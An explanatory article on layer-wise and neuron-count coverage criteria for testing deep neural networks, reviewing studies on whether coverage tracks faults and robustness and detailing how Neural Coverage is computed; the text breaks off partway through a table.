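# Layer-wise distributional coverage criteria for testing neural networks

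## Test suites, layer activations and the counting of neurons

Layer-wise distributional coverage criteria are measures of how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network. They work from the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer: for each layer, a tester records the layer's outputs on every test input and scores how widely those outputs spread. The best known of these measures is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed as a replacement for an older family of criteria that count neurons one at a time. (DNN stands for deep neural network, a network with several layers.)

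NLC's standing is in dispute. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it lacks properties any coverage criterion should have. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that on transformer language models, coverage criteria indicate fairly well how varied a test suite is but are poor indicators of whether it will expose errors. Understanding either argument requires knowing the older criteria and why researchers wanted to count neurons.

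### Why testers measure coverage

A test suite is the set of inputs that a tester runs. No suite can include every possible input, so testers want some evidence that theirs is adequate. In ordinary software that evidence usually comes from a coverage criterion, a rule stating what the suite must exercise, which lets testers measure how much of it the suite has exercised. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the suite executes. Branch coverage is the share of its branches (both the "then" and the "else" of an if) that the suite takes. If no test runs a line, the tests give no information about whether that line works. Even a line that the suite runs many times can still fail on a value that the tests didn't produce.

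Safety standards still rely on coverage figures. According to *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires statement coverage for components at the lowest integrity level and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at the highest. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The network's code is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and it runs in nearly the same way for a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a stop sign. What the network has learned is in its weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on fifteen networks, including digit readers, steering controllers and malware detectors. Ten randomly picked inputs executed every line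 of the Python code for every network, and a single input was enough for most of them. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) draws on that result to explain that developers can meet the structural coverage objectives of the avionics standard DO-178C on machine-learning code, but that the coverage figure is generally not representative.

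MC/DC works no better when applied to the network itself instead of its code. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) notes that full coverage is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function that each neuron applies. The tanh function is a smooth curve, so it has no branches to cover. The more common ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. This amounts to an if-statement in every neuron, and thousands of if-statements have far too many combinations to test.

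### A network with two neurons

A network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear activation function; ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), a syllabus for professional testers, calls the result the activation value. Take a layer of two ReLU neurons that reads two sensor values, x₁ and x₂:

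n₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The input (1, 0.5) gives n₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 0. These numbers are activations, and the pair (0.5, 0) is the layer's activation vector for that input. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and their activation vectors have one entry for each. The number of neurons in a network is partly a convention. For the image classifier ResNet-50, DeepGauge (described below) counts 94,059 neurons in 176 layers, while Yuan and colleagues count 27,560 in 54 layers, so coverage percentages from different papers don't always share a denominator.

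### Neuron coverage and its descendants

Pei and colleagues proposed to cover neurons much as testers cover statements. A neuron counts as activated once at least one input in the suite drives its output above a threshold t, and neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons that the suite activates:

NC = (neurons with activation > t for at least one input) / (all neurons)

The paper's formula counts a neuron as covered only if all inputs activate it, but in the experiments and in later work, one input is enough. With activations rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each layer and the threshold t set at 0.75, the ten inputs that had executed all of the code activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network. On three classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they activated between 0.3% and 1.5%. Neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, could therefore still increase with more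 tests.

The proposal assumed that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input, independently of its neighbours. Pei and colleagues offered some support for this from LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit activated about 84 neurons each and shared 74.2 on average, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. So new kinds of input do tend to activate new neurons, but the experiment doesn't establish that neurons extract features independently.

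The DeepXplore tool also used NC as a target for generating new tests. It alters an input step by step, pushing an inactive neuron towards its threshold while driving several networks trained for the same task to disagree. In the first of three runs on 2,000 digit images, adding the coverage goal raised NC only from 69.4% to 70.6%. The average pixel distance between a generated image and its original rose from 237.9 to 283.3, and the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues took the larger distance as a gain in diversity, and the other two runs showed the same pattern. However, they measured how far each test had moved from its starting image, not how far the tests were from one another.

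One threshold per neuron is coarse, and a year later Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, turned to ranges. They ran the training data through the network, noted the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, and built several criteria, of which four became standard:

- k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections, across all neurons, that the suite reaches. Ma and colleagues used k = 1,000 and k = 10,000.
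- Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) concerns activations outside the training range. Every neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training value and one above its highest, and NBC is the share of these regions that the suite reaches.
- Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the upper half of NBC: the share of neurons that the suite drives above their highest training value. For both criteria Ma and colleagues also tried bounds half a standard deviation and a full standard deviation further out.
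- Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. Here k is small; Ma and colleagues used 1, 2 and 3.

Suppose that training gave both neurons in the two-neuron layer a range from 0 to 4. With k = 4, each neuron's range is divided into sections from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, for a total of eight sections. Three inputs score as follows.

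| Input added | (x₁, x₂) | Activation vector | NC so far (t = 0) | KMNC so far (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 1/2 | 2/8 |
| B | (2, 1.5) | (2.5, 0) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| C | (0, 2.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | 2/2 | 5/8 |

Input A activates n₁ and leaves n₂ at zero, so NC is 50%. Input B does not raise NC, because n₁ was already active, but it covers a new section of n₁'s range. Input C activates n₂, which raises NC to 100%, and KMNC is then 62.5%. TKNC with k = 1 is also 100%, since n₁ has the highest activation for A and B, and n₂ has the highest for C. NBC and SNAC are both zero because every activation lies inside the training range. A fourth input, (3, 3), would give the vector (5, 0), raising NBC to 1/4 and SNAC to 1/2 without changing KMNC.

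Coverage scores depend heavily on the parameters. Raising t from 0 to 3 lowers the NC of the three inputs from 100% to 0%. On LeNet-4, a real network that reads digits, Ma and colleagues found that the same 10,000 test images had a KMNC of 70.4% with k = 1,000 and 39.7% with k = 10,000. A single input that stays in range reaches exactly one section of each neuron, as the first row of the table shows, so nearly every input scores 1/k on its own. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, makes the same observation. KMNC is therefore useful for comparing test suites but can barely distinguish individual tests.

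Neuron counts have since appeared in the testing profession's own publications. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) list neuron coverage among the test measures for neural networks, and ASTQB's *ISTQB AI Testing v2.0 Sample Exam Answers* (2026) still include a question on this kind of structural coverage. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to doubt that the counts reflect the quality of a test suite.

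### What a count per neuron leaves out

One objection to counting neurons is that activations are continuous, while a count records only the interval each one falls in. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) pointed out early that such counts do not measure how far the activations for one input differ from those for another. A larger k reduces this problem for KMNC, but no value of k addresses the other objection, that the neurons of a layer work together and the counts treat them separately.

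A scatter plot with n₁ on the horizontal axis, n₂ on the vertical axis and one dot for each input shows why. The dots represent the layer's joint distribution, which is how often each combination of activations occurs. Projecting the dots onto the horizontal axis leaves only the distribution of n₁, and projecting them onto the vertical axis leaves only that of n₂. NC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC use only these two separate distributions.

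Now compare two suites of four inputs each.

- The "line" suite has the activation vectors (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5), (2.5, 2.5) and (3.5, 3.5). Its dots climb in a straight line from the lower left of the plot to the upper right.
- The "square" suite has (0.5, 2.5), (1.5, 0.5), (2.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 1.5). Its dots sit at the corners of a tilted square around the middle of the plot.

In both suites, each neuron takes each of the values 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 once. Both suites therefore have an NC of 100%, a KMNC of 8/8, and an NBC and SNAC of zero. Yet the rest of the network receives different signals. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) stress in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that a neuron in the next layer depends on the combination of values in the layer before it. If one such neuron computes n₁ − n₂ before applying its activation function, the result is 0 for all four inputs in the line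 suite, but −2, 1, −1 and 2 in the square suite. The line suite hardly tests that neuron, and counting the values of n₁ and n₂ separately cannot reveal this.

Two standard statistics capture the difference. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean, and it grows as the activations spread out. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means:

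variance of n₁ = E[(n₁ − E[n₁])²]

covariance of n₁ and n₂ = E[(n₁ − E[n₁])(n₂ − E[n₂])]

where E stands for the average over the suite. Covariance is positive when the two neurons tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and near zero when there is no straight-line relation between them. In both suites the mean of each neuron is 2 and its variance is 1.25. The covariance is 1.25 for the line suite and 0 for the square suite. A covariance matrix collects all of these numbers in one table, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For two neurons it has four entries, and for a layer of m neurons it has m × m.

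Trained networks also behave this way. Yuan and colleagues extended a network whose last layer had two neurons into three models of handwritten digits: a classifier, an image generator and a generator that also receives the digit's label. In the classifier and the plain generator, the points in the scatter plot formed separate regions for different digits. They did not in the generator with labels, although both generators had the same architecture, inputs and range of outputs. In the classifier, the two neurons' outputs rose together for images of 1 and moved in opposite directions for images of 9. Images of 1 alone maximized NC on these two neurons.

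Yuan and colleagues add that a neuron count should not change when a cloud of dots is rotated by 90 degrees. That holds only when the cloud covers the same sections on both axes, as the line suite does. A quarter turn about its centre makes the line fall instead of rise and changes the covariance from 1.25 to −1.25, but every per-neuron count stays the same. NLC sums absolute values, so the change of sign does not affect it either. TKNC is a partial exception among the older criteria because it compares neurons within a layer, but it records only which neurons ranked highest. With two neurons and k = 1, any suite in which each neuron ranks first at least once scores 100%.

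Ren and colleagues give a general definition that covers both approaches. Under it, a tester divides the network into units, computes a value for each unit from its activations over the whole suite, and adds up the values, sometimes dividing the sum by the number of units. For NC, the unit is a neuron and its value is 1 or 0. A unit can also be a whole layer, or a set of neurons spread over several layers. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 studies, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) classed 33.3% of the criteria for feedforward networks (those in which signals run only from input to output) as neuron-wise and 27.1% as layer-wise. However, the layer-wise group includes TKNC and other counts.

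Distributional criteria treat each layer as a unit and measure how a test suite's activation vectors are spread in the joint space of the layer's neurons. NLC uses the sizes of the entries in each layer's covariance matrix, while other criteria use clusters, distances or volumes.

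## Evidence that neuron counts do not track test quality

The line and square suites show that a neuron count can miss a difference between two test suites, but not that the difference matters in practice. From 2019 onwards, several groups of researchers investigated this on trained networks by testing whether suites with higher counts expose more errors, and whether retraining on them makes a network harder to fool. The answer was mostly no, although the definition of "error" varied between experiments.

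Many of the experiments use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model err. Two standard methods for making them are projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). PGD repeatedly nudges the pixels of an image in whatever direction most increases the model's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. CW looks for a small change that causes an error.

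### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

If high neuron coverage makes a test suite good, a tool that raises it should produce good suites. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) built such a tool and examined the suites it produced. They used eight networks with between 478 and 563,210 neurons. Four classify handwritten digits from MNIST, two classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and two steer a car from camera images. Each suite started as 100 images, which the researchers altered with the adversarial attacks PGD or CW.

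To both attacks they added a penalty. For CW, the tool looks for the altered image that minimizes

(attack loss) + (size of the change) + λ · Σₗ KL(activations of layer l, uniform distribution)

The KL divergence in the last term measures how far a layer is from a state in which all of its neurons are equally active. Reducing it increases the activity of less active neurons, which raises NC. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 100,000. With a threshold of t = 0.2, NC rose by an average of 17% relative to the unaltered images and nearly doubled in the network where it rose most.

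The experiment produced 2,095 suites. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted every successful attack as a defect, so a suite's defect rate was the share of its images that the network got wrong. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 possible correlations between NC and the defect rate. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both for the same ten-layer digit network under CW, and 33 were negative. As λ rose from 0 to 100,000, the average defect rate fell from 65% to 35%.

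At thresholds of 0.2 and above, the correlation averaged over the networks lies between −0.08 and 0.09, which amounts to no relation between neuron coverage and defects. The conclusion in the paper's abstract, that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, is therefore too strong. Some of the fall from 65% to 35% is also expected, because an attack that must even out the activations as well has less freedom to cause errors.

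Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how natural the altered photographs looked with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is low when they are similar. Higher NC was not strongly associated with lower FID in any configuration. In one pair of suites, the first had an NC of 29% and an FID of 0.10, while the second had an NC of 33%, an FID of 2.96 and visibly noisier images.

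Raising NC could also skew the network's answers. In one experiment, researchers altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit until NC was about 40% above its starting value. The network then answered "8" for 45% of the images. Images of 8 already activate many neurons, whatever the threshold, so the easiest way to raise NC is to make every image a little more like an 8. Digits with low initial NC, such as 6 and 1, were among the rarest answers. The two-neuron classifier shows a similar bias, since images of 1 alone maximized its NC.

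Another generator might avoid these side effects, so Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined suites from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks. For DeepXplore, they found no strong positive correlation between NC and defects, naturalness or evenness of answers. For DeepTest, they found a strong positive correlation only with evenness. Many of the driving images from the two tools had turned completely white but were still labeled with their original steering angle.

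### Saturation

A neuron count rises only when a test activates a unit for the first time, so it can saturate. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment, the 100 unaltered images already gave an average NC of 85.6% at t = 0, and more than 95% in three of the eight networks, which left little room for further tests to raise it.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found the same pattern with other criteria. They studied eight networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. For LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, the training images alone scored 100% on NC with t = 0.1 and t = 0.3, and more than 98% on some other criteria. When the researchers added PGD images to a test suite ten at a time, NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC all climbed steeply and then levelled off, although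 the suite kept gaining errors because PGD fooled these networks nearly every time.

Counting finer units does not necessarily solve the problem. Ma and colleagues had also proposed top-k neuron patterns (TKNP), which counts the distinct combinations of most active neurons across all layers, which are too numerous for a suite to exhaust. Yan and colleagues found that with k = 2, TKNP grew almost linearly with the number of images, and at almost the same rate for ordinary images as for adversarial ones, so it gave little information beyond the number of images. Yuan and colleagues later found that the older criteria also tend to follow the size of the suite.

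### Adversarial changes and natural errors

Much of the early support for neuron counts came from adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised most of their scores, and they inferred that a higher score may indicate a higher chance of finding defects. A short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), disputes this inference. Criteria such as KMNC divide the activation space into a very large number of small cells. According to the paper's preliminary exploration, adversarial examples are spread throughout these cells, while the available natural inputs are very sparse. An adversarial search will therefore find errors in whichever cells it visits, and it finds them because it is designed to, not because it covers many cells.

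Yan and colleagues modified a gradient-based attack to limit the change in coverage as it altered an image. The attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time on every network. An input can therefore expose an error without the rise in coverage that Ma and colleagues observed.

Adversarial examples are also mostly unrealistic, so a tester who wants to know how a network will do on ordinary photographs needs evidence from ordinary photographs. The most detailed evidence comes from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021), which used six combinations of network and image dataset. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

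Their first problem was what to count. A network may get fifty images wrong for one underlying reason, and a suite containing all fifty has found one fault, not fifty. A network has no faulty line of code to point to, however, so the researchers estimated faults by grouping similar errors:

1. They collected all the images that a network got wrong, from both the training and the test data.
2. VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, turned each of these images into 512 features. The researchers added two more: the correct class and the class that the network had predicted.
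3. They compressed the features into fewer dimensions and ran a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, which treats dense regions as clusters and sets stray points aside.
4. Each cluster counted as one fault. The six combinations had between 85 and 187 faults each.

To check that the failures in a cluster share a cause, they retrained two of the networks on the original training data plus 85% of one cluster and tested them on the remaining 15%. Averaged over the ten largest clusters, accuracy on those held-out images rose from zero to 67% for one network and 69% for the other. Accuracy on the other clusters reached only 28% and 30%. The clusters are therefore a rough but reasonable proxy for faults.

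Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and computed the Spearman correlation between each coverage score and the number of faults in the suite. This gave 30 configurations per criterion. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Criterion | Configurations with a significant positive correlation with faults |
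|---|---|
| KMNC | 5 of 30 |
| TKNC | 4 of 30 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage (LSC) | 3 of 30 |
| NC | 2 of 30 |
| NBC | 2 of 30 |
| SNAC | 2 of 30 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage (DSC) | 0 of 30 |

The two surprise criteria score how unusual each test's activation vector is compared with the training data, then count how many levels of surprise the suite reaches. Across all seven criteria, 18 of 210 correlations with faults were significant and positive. Chance alone would produce about five, so there may be a faint relation, but it is too weak and inconsistent for testers to rely on. For SNAC on LeNet-1, the correlation was −0.28 with suites of 100 images and 0.27 with suites of 200, both statistically significant. Geometric diversity, which measures the spread of the images' VGG-16 features without using the tested network, correlated with faults in all 30 configurations.

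The clustering affects what one can conclude about diversity but not about coverage. In preliminary experiments, neither coverage nor diversity correlated significantly with the plain share of wrong answers.

### Retraining on high-coverage inputs

In ordinary software, tests improve a program because developers fix the faults the tests expose. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is retraining on the inputs it got wrong. Pei and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 3% from retraining on DeepXplore's images, and the paper that introduced surprise adequacy reported gains of up to 77.5% against adversarial examples. If coverage tracks test quality, retraining on inputs that raise coverage should make networks more robust.

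In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared coverage with robustness across 100 networks. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each one with three methods, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack. For every network they computed eight coverage criteria, fifteen measures of attack and defence, and two measures of robustness. The robustness measures were the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest input change that can fool the network, and the global Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly the output can respond to any change in the input. The researchers found only limited correlation and concluded that improving coverage does not help to improve robustness.

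Yan and colleagues started with a training set, added the 250 adversarial images that raised coverage most, and repeated this ten times, training a network on each of the resulting sets. Coverage grew, but on LeNet-1 none of the eleven measures of robustness to attack rose or fell steadily, and the other networks behaved similarly. Across all networks, the rank correlations between coverage criteria and robustness measures lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

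They also compared retraining on coverage-guided images with adversarial training, in which a network learns from fresh PGD images throughout. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the eight networks. The last one in the table is a small convolutional network.

| Network | Method | Unaltered images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | Coverage-guided retraining | +0.1 | +2.4 | 0 |
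| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | PGD training | −1.1 | +3.4 | +19.2 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Coverage-guided retraining | −16.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | PGD training | −5.0 | −1.7 | +36.6 |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | Coverage-guided retraining | +4.3 | +6.9 | 0 |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | PGD training | −3.9 | −4.8 | +46.6 |

Coverage-guided retraining usually helped a little against further coverage-guided images, and on SVHN it also improved accuracy on unaltered images. It gave no real protection against PGD, and VGG-16 retrained this way on CIFAR-10 fell to 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. On most networks, PGD training did little or nothing for accuracy on coverage-guided images.

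### What counts in favour of neuron counts

That last result also supports coverage-guided testing. The coverage-guided images exposed errors that PGD training had not fixed, so they add some variety to a test suite. Yan and colleagues generated them with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzing tool that automatically alters images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and keeps those that raise a coverage score. The networks misclassified between 62% and 94% of DeepHunter's images, compared with 89% to 100% of PGD's, although DeepHunter did better than PGD on VGG-16.

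DeepHunter's largest pixel changes were 3 to 100 times those of PGD, but this is weak evidence of poor image quality, because rotating a picture changes many pixels and leaves its content intact. Yan and colleagues accept that pixel distance is not an ideal measure here. A more serious problem is that the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. A tool that rotated and blurred images at random, without using a coverage score, might have found much the same errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, cites DeepHunter's weaker results against PGD and the harm that Harel-Canada and colleagues' penalty did to PGD as reasons to doubt that current neuron counts can guide test generation effectively.

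The results also depend on the threshold t. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' data, the correlation between NC and CW's success on the ten-layer digit network was −0.67 with t = 0 and 0.76 with t = 0.2. On a 56-layer photograph classifier, the same change in threshold moved the correlation from −0.46 to 0.59. NC at different thresholds is hardly the same measurement. Average NC on the unaltered images fell from 85.6% with t = 0 to 1.2% with t = 0.75, and Yan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between NC at t = 0.1 and NC at t = 0.9. A poor result at one threshold therefore does not rule out a good one at another. But nobody knows the right threshold before knowing where the errors are, and a threshold that suits one network and attack may not work for another. With t = 0.2, the ten-layer network's correlation was 0.76 under CW but −0.16 under PGD.

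Yan and colleagues take it as established that higher code coverage goes with better software, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found in 2014 that code coverage is not strongly correlated with the effectiveness of a test suite. If so, code coverage has the same weakness as neuron counts. It would still be useful for finding untested lines, though. As Yan and colleagues note, covering a statement suggests that a test has exercised new functionality, while activating a neuron may not mean anything similar.

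Neuron counts do share one useful property with code coverage. Kim and colleagues point out that a count with fixed thresholds never falls when a tester adds tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making NC the objective of test generation, but they do not call it useless.

### Which objections reach beyond counting

Criteria that count neurons saturate because they are finite checklists, which a measure of spread such as variance is not. Counting also makes them depend on thresholds and ignore how neurons act together. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, but a single input that activates every neuron gives an NC of 100%. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. One picture containing both would cover both neurons. Yan and colleagues suggested that the meaning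 of a network's behaviour may lie in the distribution of the entire activation vector, and distributional criteria take up this idea.

Natural errors are a problem for any score computed from activations alone, because such a score measures where an input lands in the activation space, not whether the network's answer is right. Adversarial changes can push activations into unusual regions, and a measure of spread may respond to that at least as readily as a count does. But an ordinary photograph that the network gets wrong may have activations close to those of thousands it gets right, so it adds almost nothing to the spread. Results for the surprise criteria suggest this, since they use whole activation vectors and still did no better than KMNC on natural faults. They are an imperfect test, however, because they also end by counting intervals.

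Retraining raises a similar difficulty for every activation-based score. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the gains depended mostly on whether the training images and the later attack used the same kind of alteration, and a different coverage formula would not change that. The damage to naturalness and to the balance of answers is not limited to counts either. Harel-Canada and colleagues raised NC with a penalty on the activation pattern of a whole layer, rather than by targeting neurons one at a time. A generator rewarded for changing activations can raise its score by distorting the images, whether that score is a count or a covariance.

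## Neural Coverage: its requirements and its computation

Neural Coverage rests on the same premise as the neuron counts: a network's activations can indicate how thoroughly a test suite exercises it. The difference is in the unit, which is a whole layer instead of a single neuron. Yuan and colleagues first presented the criterion in December 2021 as *You Can't See the Forest for Its Trees* (2021). The trees are the neurons, and the forest is the distribution of a layer's activation vectors. (They write the name as "NeuraL Coverage", which explains the L in NLC.)

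### Why the layer is the unit

The argument for layer-wise coverage rests on the view that a network approximates complicated distributions in stages, with each layer extracting features from the previous layer's output and refining them. All the neurons in a layer take input from the same previous layer, so their outputs tend to vary together, and the next layer receives all of those outputs. A test suite therefore exercises the next layer by supplying varied combinations of activations. The neuron counts did not capture this kind of variety in the line and square suites.

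This is a good argument that the counts discard information the network uses, but experiments are still needed to test whether a suite that spreads a layer's activations widely is a good suite.

Measuring coverage by layer is also a compromise between using single neurons and using combinations that span several layers. NLC does not record whether unusual states in different layers occur together, so two test suites could have the same NLC on every layer and still lead the network through different sequences of states.

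### The eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for a coverage criterion and designed NLC to meet them. Kim and colleagues restate the list and number it R1 to R8. The first four requirements concern the distribution of activations:

1. A criterion should precisely describe the continuous output of a neuron. With a threshold of 0.75, NC treats activations of 0.76 and 0.99 as the same, but 0.74 and 0.76 as opposites.
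2. It should preferably capture the correlations between neurons, since the neurons of a layer process features jointly.
3. It should analyse the distribution of outputs within a layer. For two neurons, this means the shape of the cloud of dots in the scatter plot.
4. It should consider density. Dense regions of the cloud typically correspond to common behaviour, while sparse ones may correspond to rare or anomalous behaviour. KMNC ignores this, because a section counts once whether one input or a thousand inputs land in it.

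The other four are practical:

5. A criterion should be able to use prior knowledge from the training data, from which the network learned its distributions.
6. It should allow computation in matrix form, because deep-learning software and graphics processors are built for matrix operations.
7. It should have an efficient incremental update. A fuzzing tool generates new inputs continually, and recomputing the score from the beginning for each one would be slow.
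8. It should ideally have no hyperparameters, which are settings that a tester must choose, such as the threshold t in NC or the number of sections k in KMNC.

A covariance matrix is a natural candidate for meeting the first four requirements. Its entries are averages of continuous quantities, so it needs no thresholds or sections. The off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of neurons vary together, and the full matrix gives the width and tilt of the cloud of activation vectors. The averaging also accounts for density, because a vector produced by a thousand inputs counts a thousand times. NLC then reduces the matrix to one number, and Kim and colleagues argue that this loses much of the information.

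Yuan and colleagues scored the existing criteria against their own list of eight requirements, and only NLC met them all. This is weak evidence for NLC, because researchers who propose both a criterion and its requirements will usually find that the two match, and words such as "precisely" and "efficient" in the requirements leave room for judgement. The first requirement also rules out every criterion based on counting neurons before any experiment is run, because counting requires reducing each neuron's continuous output to a yes or a no.

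Kim and colleagues accept the scoring and call the list an appealing framework, but they object to its omissions. The eight requirements don't include monotonicity (adding tests must never lower the score), order independence (the same tests must give the same score in any order), or a known maximum score. They also don't include finding errors.

### From activations to a score

Take a layer of m neurons and a suite of n inputs. The calculation has five steps.

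1. The tester runs every input through the network and records the layer's activation vectors, a₁ to aₙ.
2. The average of these vectors is the mean vector μ, which holds the mean activation of each neuron.
3. The covariance matrix C is the average, over all inputs, of each vector's deviation from the mean multiplied by itself:

   C = (1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − μ)(aᵢ − μ)ᵀ

4. The layer's score is the mean absolute entry of this matrix:

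   NLC(layer) = (1/m²) · Σⱼ Σₖ |Cⱼₖ|

5. The network's score is the sum over its layers:

   NLC = Σ NLC(layer)

The raised T in step 3 turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the column of m deviations by this row gives an m × m table containing the product of every pair of deviations. Each input contributes one such table, and C is the average of these tables. The entry Cⱼₖ is the covariance of neurons j and k.

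A computer doesn't need to build these tables one at a time, because it can compute C with a single matrix multiplication. If X is the table with one row per input and one column per neuron, with the means subtracted, then C = XᵀX/n. NLC therefore meets the sixth requirement easily.

For a layer with one neuron, the score is that neuron's variance. A suite with a single input scores zero on every layer because one point has no spread. The absolute values prevent positive and negative covariances from cancelling out. The division by m² prevents a layer from scoring higher just because it has more neurons. The general formula that Ren and colleagues print for NLC omits this division, so anyone comparing scores from different papers should check whether each one includes it.

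NLC has no comparable correction for the number of layers. Its last step adds up the layers' values without averaging them, so a deep network can score higher than a shallow one even if their layers' outputs are equally spread out. NLC is therefore suited to comparing test suites on one network, not to comparing networks.

### One number per channel

The first step assumes that each neuron produces one number for each input, which is not true of most image networks. Their convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of outputs with one for each position. NLC treats the whole channel as one neuron. The neuron counts in *You Can't See the Forest for Its Trees* confirm this. The count for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 is 26,570, which equals the network's 26,560 convolutional channels plus its 10 final outputs, one for each class. The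 ImageNet version has 1,000 final outputs, so its count is 27,560.

Ren and colleagues note that testers commonly reduce each grid to one number by pooling the channel's outputs across positions, for example by averaging them. Averaging discards a feature's location and can give the same activation to a channel that responds strongly in one corner of the picture and one that responds weakly everywhere.

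Treating every output as a separate neuron would be impractical. For a standard 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the first layer of ResNet-50 produces 64 grids of 112 × 112 outputs, or 802,816 numbers. Their covariance matrix would have about 645 billion entries and take up 2.6 terabytes at four bytes per entry. With one number per channel, the matrix is 64 × 64 and has 4,096 entries.

Language models raise the same question, because a transformer computes a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Ren and colleagues averaged these vectors, so a text of any length gives one activation vector per layer. They also had to decide which numbers inside a transformer count as neurons. NLC's formula has no hyperparameters, but applying it to a real network still requires such decisions.

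### Adding inputs in batches

For the seventh requirement, Yuan and colleagues give an update rule that adds a batch of inputs without revisiting earlier ones. For each layer, the tester stores only the number of inputs so far, n, the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix C. If a new batch has k inputs, mean vector μ_B and covariance matrix C_B, then the new values are:

μ′ = (n·μ + k·μ_B) / (n + k)

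C′ = (n·C + k·C_B) / (n + k) + [n·k / (n + k)²] · (μ − μ_B)(μ − μ_B)ᵀ

The result is the same as processing all n + k inputs together, apart from rounding errors. The first part of the second formula is a weighted average of the old spread and the spread within the batch. The second part accounts for the distance between the two means, because a tight batch far from the existing inputs also widens the distribution.

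Suppose, for example, that two inputs produce the activation vectors (0, 0) and (2, 2) in a layer with two neurons. Each neuron has a mean activation of 1, so the deviations from the mean are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Each neuron has a variance of 1, and their covariance is also 1. All four entries of the covariance matrix are therefore 1, and the layer's NLC is 1.0.

Now add a batch with the activation vectors (0, 2) and (2, 0). Its means are also 1 and its variances are also 1, but its covariance is −1, because one neuron is high whenever the other is low. The means of the two pairs coincide, so the second part of the formula is zero, and the new matrix is the plain average of the two old ones:

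| | Variance of n₁ | Variance of n₂ | Covariance | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
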